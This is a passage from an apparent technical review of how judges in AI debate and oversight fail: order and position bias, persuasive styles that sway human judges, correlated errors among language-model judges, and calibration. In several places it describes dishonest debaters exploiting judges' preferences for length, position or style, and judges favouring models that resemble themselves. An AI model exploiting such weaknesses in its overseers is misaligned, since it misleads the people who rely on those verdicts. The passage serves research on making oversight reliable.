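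Repeating a comparison in the original order helps show whether a verdict changed because of the swap or because the judge's answers vary between runs. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) did this with four small open models that compared pairs of responses. On a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge, so order caused these reversals. The models were set to choose the most probable next word every time, and a judge running with more randomness would need the same control.

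### Judges that are consistently wrong

In the example, the 180 questions the judge got wrong in both orders are the ones to examine for truth-correlated error. If its two verdicts on each question were unrelated, it would get about 0.24 × 0.32 = 7.7% of the 1,000 questions, or 77, wrong in both orders. The roughly 100 additional errors suggest that something in the questions or the transcripts misled it.

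Persistent errors alone do not prove that a judge's errors depend on which answer is true. Suppose a judge makes 180 persistent errors on 1,000 questions, where "yes" is true for 500 and "no" is true for the other 500. If 150 of the errors fall on questions where "yes" is true, the judge is persistently wrong on 30% of those questions and only 6% of the others. If the errors split 90 and 90, the rate is 18% for both groups, and this comparison shows no dependence on which answer is true.

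The error may also come from the particular debate transcript. Both verdicts rest on the same arguments, so an honest debater who missed the key passage will lose in both orders. New debates on the 180 questions would show which ones the honest side can win with better arguments. A mistake in the answer key can also produce an error in both orders.

High swap consistency is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The judges that Shaik and colleagues tested reversed their verdicts on 31% to 50% of 534 pairs with known answers. On the other pairs, they were right only 60% to 69% of the time, so discarding the reversed verdicts would have removed many errors but left about a third of the remaining verdicts wrong.

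A judge that reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped may still have had some idea which answer was right. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked language models to choose between a sound research design and a copy with a planted flaw. The models often picked the sound design in one order but not the other. For these cases, another model checked whether the explanation given with the correct verdict identified the planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified it in 92% of cases and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 in 76%. The models had usually found the flaw in one order but failed to find it or act on it in the other. Treating every reversal as a random guess would therefore understate what such judges can detect.

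### Which judges prefer a position

Khan and colleagues swapped the answers and the debaters' places together while keeping the arguments the same, so their test can't distinguish a judge that prefers the letter A from one that prefers whatever it reads first. On the 47 questions from their human test, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest order effect of the judges they compared. GPT-4-Turbo's was similar to that of human judges, who saw the answers in random order. The human effect was larger when people had to guess without reading any arguments. GPT-4-Base, a version without assistant training, always chose A when the researchers tried to use it to measure confidence, so its swap consistency would be zero.

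These models are now old, but newer ones still have position preferences. One way to measure a preference is to take the first position's share of verdicts across both orders and find its distance from one half. In the example, the answer shown first wins 620 + 180 + 2 × 140 = 1,080 of the 2,000 verdicts, or 54%, so the preference is 0.04. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this for 21 judges comparing chatbot answers. The preference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. More recent and capable models generally had weaker preferences, but GPT-5.4 still scored 0.083, meaning one position won about 58% of the time.

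A judge can score low on this measure and still often reverse its verdict when the answers are swapped, because preferences for the first answer on some questions can cancel preferences for the second on others. Repeating trials in the same order can't reveal a position preference. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdict on repeated trials but had position preferences above 0.10.

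A judge's preference for one position can also change with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) classified the verdicts that changed with the order when models compared text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. On the chatbot answers that Norman and colleagues used, the same model's preference was only 0.041. The two studies also used different prompts, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but a judge that passes an order test on one task still needs testing on other tasks.

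### Why judging both orders left average accuracy unchanged

Kenton and colleagues judged questions in both orders and found no significant change in average accuracy compared with a single random order. But their judges often preferred one position in the order, more in debates than when answering directly or questioning a consultant.

These findings are compatible because choosing the order by coin flip already averages over the two positions, so it gives the same 72% in the example as judging both orders. Judging both only makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 questions, it narrows the 95% interval from about ±2.8 points to ±2.4. Using the same 2,000 verdicts on 2,000 different questions would narrow it to ±2.0. Kenton and colleagues likewise saw only a slight fall in variance, which supports their advice to randomise the order when only average accuracy matters.

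Khan and colleagues showed the judge the same debate in a different order, while Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate for the reverse order. The second method cannot isolate the effect of position, because a changed verdict might come from the order or from the new arguments. But it gives better evidence about hard questions, because a judge who is wrong after two separate debates is less likely to have been misled by one badly argued transcript.

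Judging each pair of answers in only one order can mislead unless a coin flip decides which answer comes first. Kenton and colleagues noted that Khan and colleagues' single-order runs always put the correct answer first, which would raise the example judge's accuracy from 72% to 76%. Khan and colleagues also warned that judging in only one order could inflate accuracy. RewardBench, a widely used test of judge models, lists every correct answer first too, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100% unless the experimenters shuffled the answers within each pair, as Norman and colleagues did.

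Rearranging a transcript works best when the debaters write each round at the same time, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. If they take turns, swapping the order puts replies before the arguments they answer, so experimenters have to run a new debate with the speaking order reversed. Speaking order can then affect the arguments as well as the judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong and two weak language models took turns discussing questions and chose answers by majority vote. The group's answers were more accurate when the strong model spoke first than when it spoke last. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between debates with simultaneous turns and debates with alternating turns, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the format.

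### Giving a feature to each side in turn

Position is only one feature that can influence a judge. An argument might also be longer, more confident or written in a more formal style. To test any of these, experimenters make two versions of a debate, one in which the side defending the truth has the feature and one in which the false side has it, and keep everything else the same. The four outcomes become right both times, wrong both times, siding with the feature both times, and siding against it both times. The average effect on a side's chance of winning is

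shift = ½ × [P(the side wins when it has the feature) − P(the side wins when its opponent has it)].

If the feature is coming first, the example judge's shift is ½ × (76% − 68%) = 4 percentage points, the same as its position preference of 0.04.

A comparison without this crossing can mislead. If honest debaters write longer arguments, a judge that favors length will look accurate, but it will lose that accuracy once dishonest debaters learn to write at length too.

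When Khan and colleagues compared debaters, each pair argued every question twice, swapping answers in between, so that neither debater benefited from getting the easier side. In one tournament, the debaters were Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to write 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, favoured the longer arguments. Part of this preference may have been reasonable, because longer arguments can contain more evidence. The researchers then imposed strict word limits in their main experiments.

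### A persuasive style on the true or the false side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) applied this design to human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each story had one plain debate and 16 in which the researchers rewrote only one side's arguments, using a style intended to exploit a known bias in human judgment. They tested four styles, with two versions of each style for each side. The analysis covered 369 participants, who each judged one debate without seeing the story.

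The side that spoke first, side A, won 66.9% of verdicts when it used one of the styles and 49.7% when its opponent did. The reported shift towards the side with the style is half of this difference, or 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was significant alone, and the study had too few participants to tell whether one style worked better than another.

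Differences between the stories cannot explain the shift, because every story appeared with each style on each side. The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if participants were independent, although several people read each debate and all the debates came from only four stories. One of the styles also added a supporting reason, so its effect might not be due to presentation alone.

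The researchers also selected debates that were likely to produce an effect. Six language models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if the style changed at least one model's verdict in favor of the side using it and changed none against that side. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of selected examples on people, and typical uses of the same styles might have a smaller effect.

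Participants were also easily swayed because they could barely tell who was guilty. Judging from the published figures, only about 52% of them chose the culprit, compared with 84% to 88% accuracy in the human-judged debates about hidden stories. The researchers had deliberately paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery most often thought guilty. Participants had to spend only 61 to 83 seconds reading, though they could take longer, and they earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict. Judges with better evidence and more time might depend less on style.

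A style that helps both sides equally still makes errors depend on which answer is true if one side uses it more. With a shift of this size, judges would be wrong about 17 percentage points more often if only dishonest debaters used the style than if only honest debaters did. If both used it equally well, the effects might cancel, but the study had no debates in which both sides used a style.

Noticing the style did not make people more accurate. The 88 participants who correctly identified the styled side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who judged a styled debate. But their accuracy was 52%, almost the same as the others' 51%, because distrusting a side for its style is a mistake when that side is right. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

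### Did speaking first help?

Liu and colleagues also report a much larger effect of speaking order. Participants chose the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. They call this a first-speaker advantage and argue that balancing the order across stories let them measure it without confounding.

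The design does not support such a firm conclusion. The true side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing two different pairs of stories. If the first pair was easier, the same gap would appear even if order had no effect.

The published data allow a rough check. The figures for people in this table come from the 242 participants whose explanations of their verdicts the researchers analysed. The figures for models combine the verdicts of six language models on all 17 debates about each story.

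| Story | True side speaks | People choosing the culprit | Models choosing the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 51% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 34% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 56% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 71% |

The last two stories have the same speaking order, yet people's accuracy on them differs by 22 points, as much as the supposed effect of order. Differences between stories could therefore produce the whole gap. If order had no effect and the researchers had chosen at random which two stories put the true side first, they would have chosen the two easiest for human judges one time in six. The reported p-value, below 0.001, accounts for random variation between participants but not for there being only four stories.

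The explanations suggest that the stories differed in how much participants relied on physical evidence. In *The Diamond Necklace*, marks in a carpet point to the culprit's pointed heels, while an innocent colonel has pockets large enough to hide the necklace. Participants who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. In the two stories where the true side spoke second, participants cited physical evidence only three times in total. They relied more on who had the opportunity or who behaved suspiciously, which more often led them to the wrong person.

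The model judges showed the opposite pattern, choosing the culprit in 43% of verdicts when the true side spoke first and 63% when it spoke second. The models read the same debates as the people, so this counts against the idea that the true side simply had stronger arguments in the first two stories. It does not rule that idea out, because the models may prefer the second speaker, and order is also confounded with story in their results. People may well favour the first speaker, but these data cannot separate that preference from the difficulty of the stories.

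A direct test would generate each debate again with the speaking order reversed and show the two versions to different people. For an effect as large as the reported 22 points, about 80 participants per order would usually be enough, less than half the size of the original study. This would settle whether first speakers had an advantage in these four stories, but finding out whether they generally do would take many more stories, each debated in both orders.

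## Comparing independent judges

When a judge picks the same wrong answer in both orders, the cause may be the judge, the arguments or the question. Verdicts from other judges help distinguish these causes. If the error is specific to one judge, most of the others will get the question right and outvote it. If the arguments or the question mislead everyone, the others will make the same error and the majority verdict will be wrong too.

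### What a vote cancels

Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, so that an error by one judge makes an error by another no more likely. The majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. Now suppose instead that all three fail together on 10% of the questions. To be right 80% of the time overall, each judge must also err, independently, on one ninth of the rest. The majority's error rate is then

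0.10 + 0.90 × [3 × (1/9)² × (8/9) + (1/9)³] ≈ 0.131.

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the majority's error rate never falls below 10%.

| | Independent errors | All fail together on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Majority of nine is wrong | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Three judges are unanimous | 52% | 73% |
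| Unanimous verdicts of three that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |

Shared failures make the judges agree more often, while making their agreement much weaker evidence that they are right.

### Measuring agreement

Two judges who both say "yes" to most questions will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

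where the expected agreement depends on how often each judge gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each judge in the example says "yes" half the time, the expected agreement is 50%. A pair with independent errors agrees on 68% of questions, which gives a kappa of 0.36, and a pair with shared failures agrees on 82%, which gives 0.64.

Kappa is above zero even for the independent pair, because two accurate judges agree whenever both are right. To isolate shared errors, experimenters can replace kappa's chance agreement with the agreement expected from the judges' accuracies, here 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The result, called error consistency, is 0 for the independent pair and 0.44 for the pair with shared failures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends it to multiple-choice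 questions with a measure called CAPA. CAPA uses the probability that a model gives to each option, and it does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

Another measure is how often two judges chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. It suits multiple-choice tests but is useless in a debate between two answers, because there is only one wrong answer to choose. Experimenters can instead compare how often both judges are wrong with how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. In the example, both are wrong on 11.1% of questions, 2.8 times the 4% expected.

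Agreement among judges cannot show that they are right. If every judge in the example reversed every verdict, accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%, but kappa and error consistency would not change. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes the same point about vote entropy, a measure of how divided a panel is. Vote entropy is zero whether the panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

### Splitting shared errors by the correct answer

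Voting can also make errors depend more strongly on which answer is true. Suppose the three judges check 500 correct and 500 flawed solutions, and the 100 shared failures are all flawed solutions that look tidy.

| | One judge | Majority of three | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions rejected | 11.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Flawed solutions accepted | 28.9% | 22.7% | 20% |

A single judge is 2.6 times as likely to err on a flawed solution as on a correct one. For a majority vote of three judges, the ratio is 6.6. The vote removes scattered errors on both kinds of solution and leaves the shared ones, which are all cases where the judges accepted a flawed solution.

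To find such a pattern, experimenters count how often the judges err together separately for each true answer. Combining the groups can mislead, because judges with the same leaning will seem to share errors even if they err independently within each group. Take two verifiers that each wrongly reject 8% of correct solutions and wrongly accept 38% of flawed ones, like the example verifier used earlier. Suppose that within each group their errors coincide only by chance. Over an even mix, the correlation between their errors is still 0.13, because both make most of their errors on flawed solutions. (An error correlation of 0 means that errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that two judges always err on the same questions.)

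In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts had marked each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote did not help, rejecting only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this imbalance because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

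A stricter rule, which rejected feedback if any four of the 14 judges objected, caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid, for a Youden's J of 0.26. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback and accepted 83.8% of the valid, for a J of 0.37, so this one judge separated valid from invalid feedback better than the best vote of all 14. Jain and colleagues also needed the human labels to find that four objections was the best threshold.

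### Pooling verdicts in debates

Khan and colleagues had four to eight people judge each of 47 test questions in each format, so they could combine the verdicts into panels of different sizes. They tried a simple majority, the verdict of the most confident judge, and two kinds of vote weighted by each judge's confidence. All of these raised accuracy in every format. The weighted votes did best, raising accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98% with up to six judges.

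If every judge had erred on the same 12% of questions, voting would have left accuracy at 88%. Six independent judges would have reached about 98.6% by majority vote, with ties broken at random. The actual result is much closer to what independent judges would achieve. On 47 questions, 98% accuracy means one wrong verdict and 95% means two or three, so most judges chose the false answer on only a few questions. This is some of the best available evidence that human errors in debate are not concentrated on a fixed set of questions, at least for fiction that the judges have not read.

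The pooled votes do not show how much the judges' own judgement varied, because the debates varied too. In the interactive format, each judge's questions produced a different transcript, so a vote combined several debates as well as several judges. Khan and colleagues do not establish whether pooling mainly corrected judges' mistakes or mainly made up for debates in which the honest debater argued badly. Separating these effects would require several people to judge each of several debates on the same question. If verdicts differed mostly between debates, better debaters would help more than extra judges.

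Khan and colleagues chose their judges partly for agreeing with one another, which also affects the result. This probably removed careless people, but it could also have removed someone who saw through an argument that fooled the rest. The remaining judges would then share more errors than a random group, and their agreement would partly reflect how the researchers chose them. An unselected group might start with lower accuracy and gain more from voting.

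Pooling judges' votes also raised accuracy in consultancies, though it stayed below that of pooled debates. Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random for each session, so judges of the same question often heard consultants arguing for opposite answers. Their combined vote then reflected arguments for both sides, although each judge had heard only one.

Accuracy improved less when the panel was made from one language model. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo for several verdicts on the same transcript, with enough randomness for them to differ, and took the majority. On 400 questions, three votes raised accuracy in debates by about 4 percentage points, which removed 19% of the errors, and more votes didn't raise it further. In consultancies, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point, which could easily be chance.

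Repeated verdicts from one model are not independent, because every run has the same knowledge and blind spots. Voting over them cancels only the variation between runs. As with the human judge in Hilton and Irving's model, it moves the verdict on each question towards the answer the judge already favours, which raises accuracy when that answer is right and lowers it when it is wrong. In consultancies, where model judges were right little more than half the time, these gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

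### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Using several models instead of one should help if they fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested this with two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

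The random baseline somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and independent judges would tend to choose them too. But Kim and colleagues found that agreement varied between models in ways that tempting options alone do not explain. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and higher still when both models were accurate. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although no public information links them.

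Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which corrects for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

These shared mistakes affect verdicts when one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-form answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for the judged models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51%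 to 41%).

Kim and colleagues describe how this happens when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and it rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones. Both errors matter in oversight, where the judge is usually weaker than the model it judges.

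### Panels of model judges

Researchers in 2026 measured how much independent evidence a panel provides. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the effective number of votes is

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

The three judges with shared failures have an error correlation ρ of 0.44, so they provide 3 ÷ 1.89 ≈ 1.6 effective votes. This number stays below 1 ÷ ρ, here 2.25, no matter how many judges with the same correlation are added. The effective vote count measures how much averaging over judges reduces noise, but it does not predict how often the majority is right.

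Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The nine judges provided 2.2 effective votes. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, and choosing one judge from each family did not help. The three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies.

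Some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where human annotators disagreed most, so the models may have shared a reasonable minority reading. But the problem persisted on a test of chatbot answers with fixed labels, where the same nine judges provided 2.0 effective votes.

The 51 shared failures in Kohli's breakdown can also be roughly split by correct label. All nine judges were wrong on at least 23 of the 476 pairs where the first sentence implied the second (4.8%), 14 of the 359 neutral pairs (3.9%) and 7 of the 165 contradictions (4.2%). The breakdown does not give the correct label for the other seven failures. If all seven were contradictions, that rate would be 8.5%. Unlike the judges of student feedback, this panel shows no clear sign of failing together more often when a particular answer was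 true.

Kohli emphasises that the judges chose "contradiction" in 26 of the 51 failures, although only 16.5% of pairs were contradictions. This comparison overstates the judges' leaning towards "contradiction", which can be a wrong answer only for the other 83.5% of pairs. Judges with no leaning would have chosen it in about 21 of the 51 failures, so the excess could be chance.

More capable judges still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on pairs of responses with known preferred answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three provided 1.4 effective votes, and their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs, barely better than one judge.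 The errors of leading models were almost unrelated to those of small open models, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of all eleven was right on only 91.5% of pairs because the small models were less accurate.

A panel can be unreliable even when the average correlation between its judges' errors is low. In one test, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that errors clustered among judges with strong position preferences. As they increased the share of altered labels to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel's apparent number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But the verdicts with the strongest majorities became less reliable, and with 20% of labels altered, only 79% of them were right. The test was artificial, but it shows why experimenters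 should look for groups of judges that fail together instead of relying on the average.

Other panels have gained little or nothing over their best member. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* scored 89.61%, 0.06 points more than its best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

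These comparisons are a little unfair to panels, because finding the best judge requires an answer key. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, about the same as its best judge but 4.5 points better than its average one. If nobody knows which judge is best, a panel is still a sensible choice. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes a stronger case for panels that vote on the answers to problems. It finds that agreement between separately trained models can identify correct answers better than a model trained to score reasoning can. It, too, treats unrelated errors as the decisive condition. Voting also has an advantage on problems with many possible wrong answers, because independent mistakes scatter across them, whereas in a debate every mistaken vote goes to the same side.

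Judges can also agree with one another against the answer key, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found for two kinds of automatic judge. Its data could not show whether the judges shared a bias or the human graders were following unwritten conventions, and settling such cases requires rechecking the labels.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

All the splits so far need an answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each judge's error rates from the verdicts alone. Their model assumes that every question has a hidden true answer and each judge has its own wrong-acceptance and wrong-rejection rates. The calculation alternates between two steps, as described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). It can start by using the majority verdicts as a provisional answer key.

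1. Estimate how common each true answer is and how often each judge errs when that answer is true.
2. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to each question, giving more weight to judges that seem more reliable:

P("yes" is true | all verdicts) ∝ P("yes" is true) × the product, over all judges, of P(that judge's verdict | "yes" is true).

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. If the model's assumptions hold, the result is the same split that a test with known answers would give. The method can also correct for a judge's bias. If a judge accepts nearly everything, the method gives little weight to its acceptances and a lot to its rejections.

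Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Shared failures break this assumption, as the three-judge example shows. Suppose "yes" and "no" are each true half the time and the judges fail equally often on both. The judges are unanimous on 73.3% of questions. If their errors were independent and each judge was right with probability p, they would be unanimous with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, and this equals 73.3% when p is about 0.90. The model would therefore estimate the following:

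| | Dawid–Skene estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 90% | 80% |
| Majority is wrong | 2.7% | 13.1% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.13% | 13.8% |

The verdicts would not reveal the mistake. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, and the model estimates seven quantities. These are two error rates for each judge and the share of questions where "yes" is true. The model fits the example perfectly. With more judges, a poor fit can show that errors are related, but not which of the unanimous verdicts are wrong.

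On Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another of Kohli's tests, it was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the majority vote. The method can still help when judges have different leanings and mostly separate errors.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate several tests for a disease that no test can identify with certainty. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that tests often work in similar ways, for instance by measuring the same substance in the blood, and that ignoring the resulting dependence can bias estimates of the tests' error rates and of how common the disease is. The dependence may exist only among patients who have the disease, or only among those who do not. Keddie, Baerenbold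 and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that researchers often cannot tell which.

In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan let the correlations between judges' votes depend on which answer is true. In their extreme example, each judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the truth, but the judges tend to vote together when "yes" is true and separately when "no" is true. A single vote therefore gives no information about the truth, and a method that assumes independence can only guess. A method that accounts for the pattern can use how strongly the judges agree and, with enough judges, be right almost every time, even when "yes" is true and most judges vote "no". They also prove that a method that assumes independence can keep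 making errors however large the panel is, even if every judge is better than chance, because it treats agreement among mistaken judges as overwhelming evidence.

Their method did better than the standard ones on three sets of real judgments, about relevance, toxicity and summaries. *CARE* (2026), which models influences that judges share, such as a preference for longer answers, also combined scores more accurately than majority voting or simple averaging. Both methods model how judges' errors are related instead of assuming that the errors are independent. But verdicts alone cannot show that either model is correct, because judges who share an insight could cast the same votes as judges who share a mistake.

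## Checking confidence against correctness

Votes alone don't distinguish a hesitant mistake from a confident one. If judges also report how confident they are, experimenters can check whether judges tend to know when they might be wrong, and can pass the doubtful cases to someone else. But confidence, like accuracy, can look good on average and still be badly misplaced when one particular answer is true.

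### Calibration curves, calibration error and the Brier score

A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. To draw a calibration curve, experimenters sort the verdicts into bands of similar confidence and plot the share of correct verdicts in each band against the band's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

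Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.64 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.07.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also report average confidence minus accuracy, here 0.75 − 0.72 = +0.03. The plus sign shows that the judge is overconfident overall, but the figure is smaller because the two gaps partly cancel.

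The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = [32 × 0.4² + 18 × 0.6² + 40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²] ÷ 100 = 0.201.

Lower is better, and a judge that always reports 50% scores 0.25. Judges get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

If this judge had reported 72% every time, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.202, almost the same as before, but its confidence would not have shown which verdicts were more reliable. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore uses the Brier score as a main measure and ECE as a secondary one. ECE is also too high in small tests. With 20 verdicts at 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an average gap of about 7 points by chance.

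### How a calibration error of zero can hide one-sided errors

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 solutions and always reports 80% confidence. It accepts 500 and rejects 500. Its acceptances are right 95% of the time and its rejections 65% of the time. Overall, 80% of its verdicts are right, so its ECE is zero.

Separate curves for acceptances and rejections show that the verifier is underconfident by 15 points when it accepts and overconfident by 15 points when it rejects. Anyone relying on the combined curve would trust its rejections too much.

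These curves still do not give the verifier's error rates. They start from the verdict and show how often it is right, whereas the wrong-acceptance and wrong-rejection rates start from the truth. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(correct | accepted) = P(accepted | correct) × P(correct) ÷ P(accepted).

In the example, 475 of the accepted solutions and 175 of the rejected ones are correct, 650 in total. The verifier accepts 475 ÷ 650 = 73.1% of the correct solutions, and the rule gives 0.731 × 0.65 ÷ 0.5 = 0.95. Because P(correct) appears in the formula, the reliability of an acceptance depends on what share of all solutions are correct.

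| Verifier | Solutions that are correct | Acceptances that are right | Rejections that are right | Correct solutions rejected | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 65% | 95% | 65% | 27% | 7% |
| The same one, given mostly flawed solutions | 10% | 53% | 97% | 27% | 7% |
| One with equal error rates | 80% | 94% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| One with equally reliable verdicts | 68% | 80% | 80% | 6% | 50% |

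When most solutions are flawed, the original verifier keeps the same error rates, but its acceptances become the unreliable verdicts. The errors of the verifier with equal error rates don't depend on whether a solution is correct, yet its two curves would look very different because most of the solutions are correct. The last verifier would pass both calibration checks if it always reported 80% confidence, even though it accepts half of all flawed solutions.

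Experimenters therefore also need to compare confidence on correct solutions with confidence on flawed ones. They first turn each verdict into a probability that the solution is correct, so that accepting with 80% confidence becomes 0.8 and rejecting with 80% confidence becomes 0.2. They then plot the distribution of these probabilities for each group. For the last verifier, half of the flawed solutions would be at 0.8, along with nearly all of the correct ones.

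Separate calibration curves for correct and flawed solutions would not show whether a judge is well calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated judge can deviate from the diagonal on both. If such a judge accepts 100 solutions with 80% confidence, 80 are correct and 20 are flawed, so its verdict is right for all the correct solutions and wrong for all the flawed ones.

### Human judges' confidence

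When Michael and colleagues grouped their judges' final verdicts into 10-point bands of confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 in debates between people, 0.16 in debates between copies of GPT-4, and 0.17 in both kinds of consultancy. Sample size may explain part of these differences. If the verdicts were spread evenly over the five bands from 50% to 100%, a perfectly calibrated judge would still have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance in the 154 human debates and 0.08 in the 76 GPT-4 consultancies.

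The researchers based their calibration curves on the probabilities that judges gave throughout each session. Judges were overconfident in the 90–100% band in all four settings. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. In human debates, final verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, little better than the 84% for all verdicts.

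GPT-4 debates had the lowest ECE when the researchers counted every turn, apparently because judges' confidence often stayed between 50% and 60%, where they were better calibrated. A low ECE can thus come from judges who have learned little and whose confidence reflects that.

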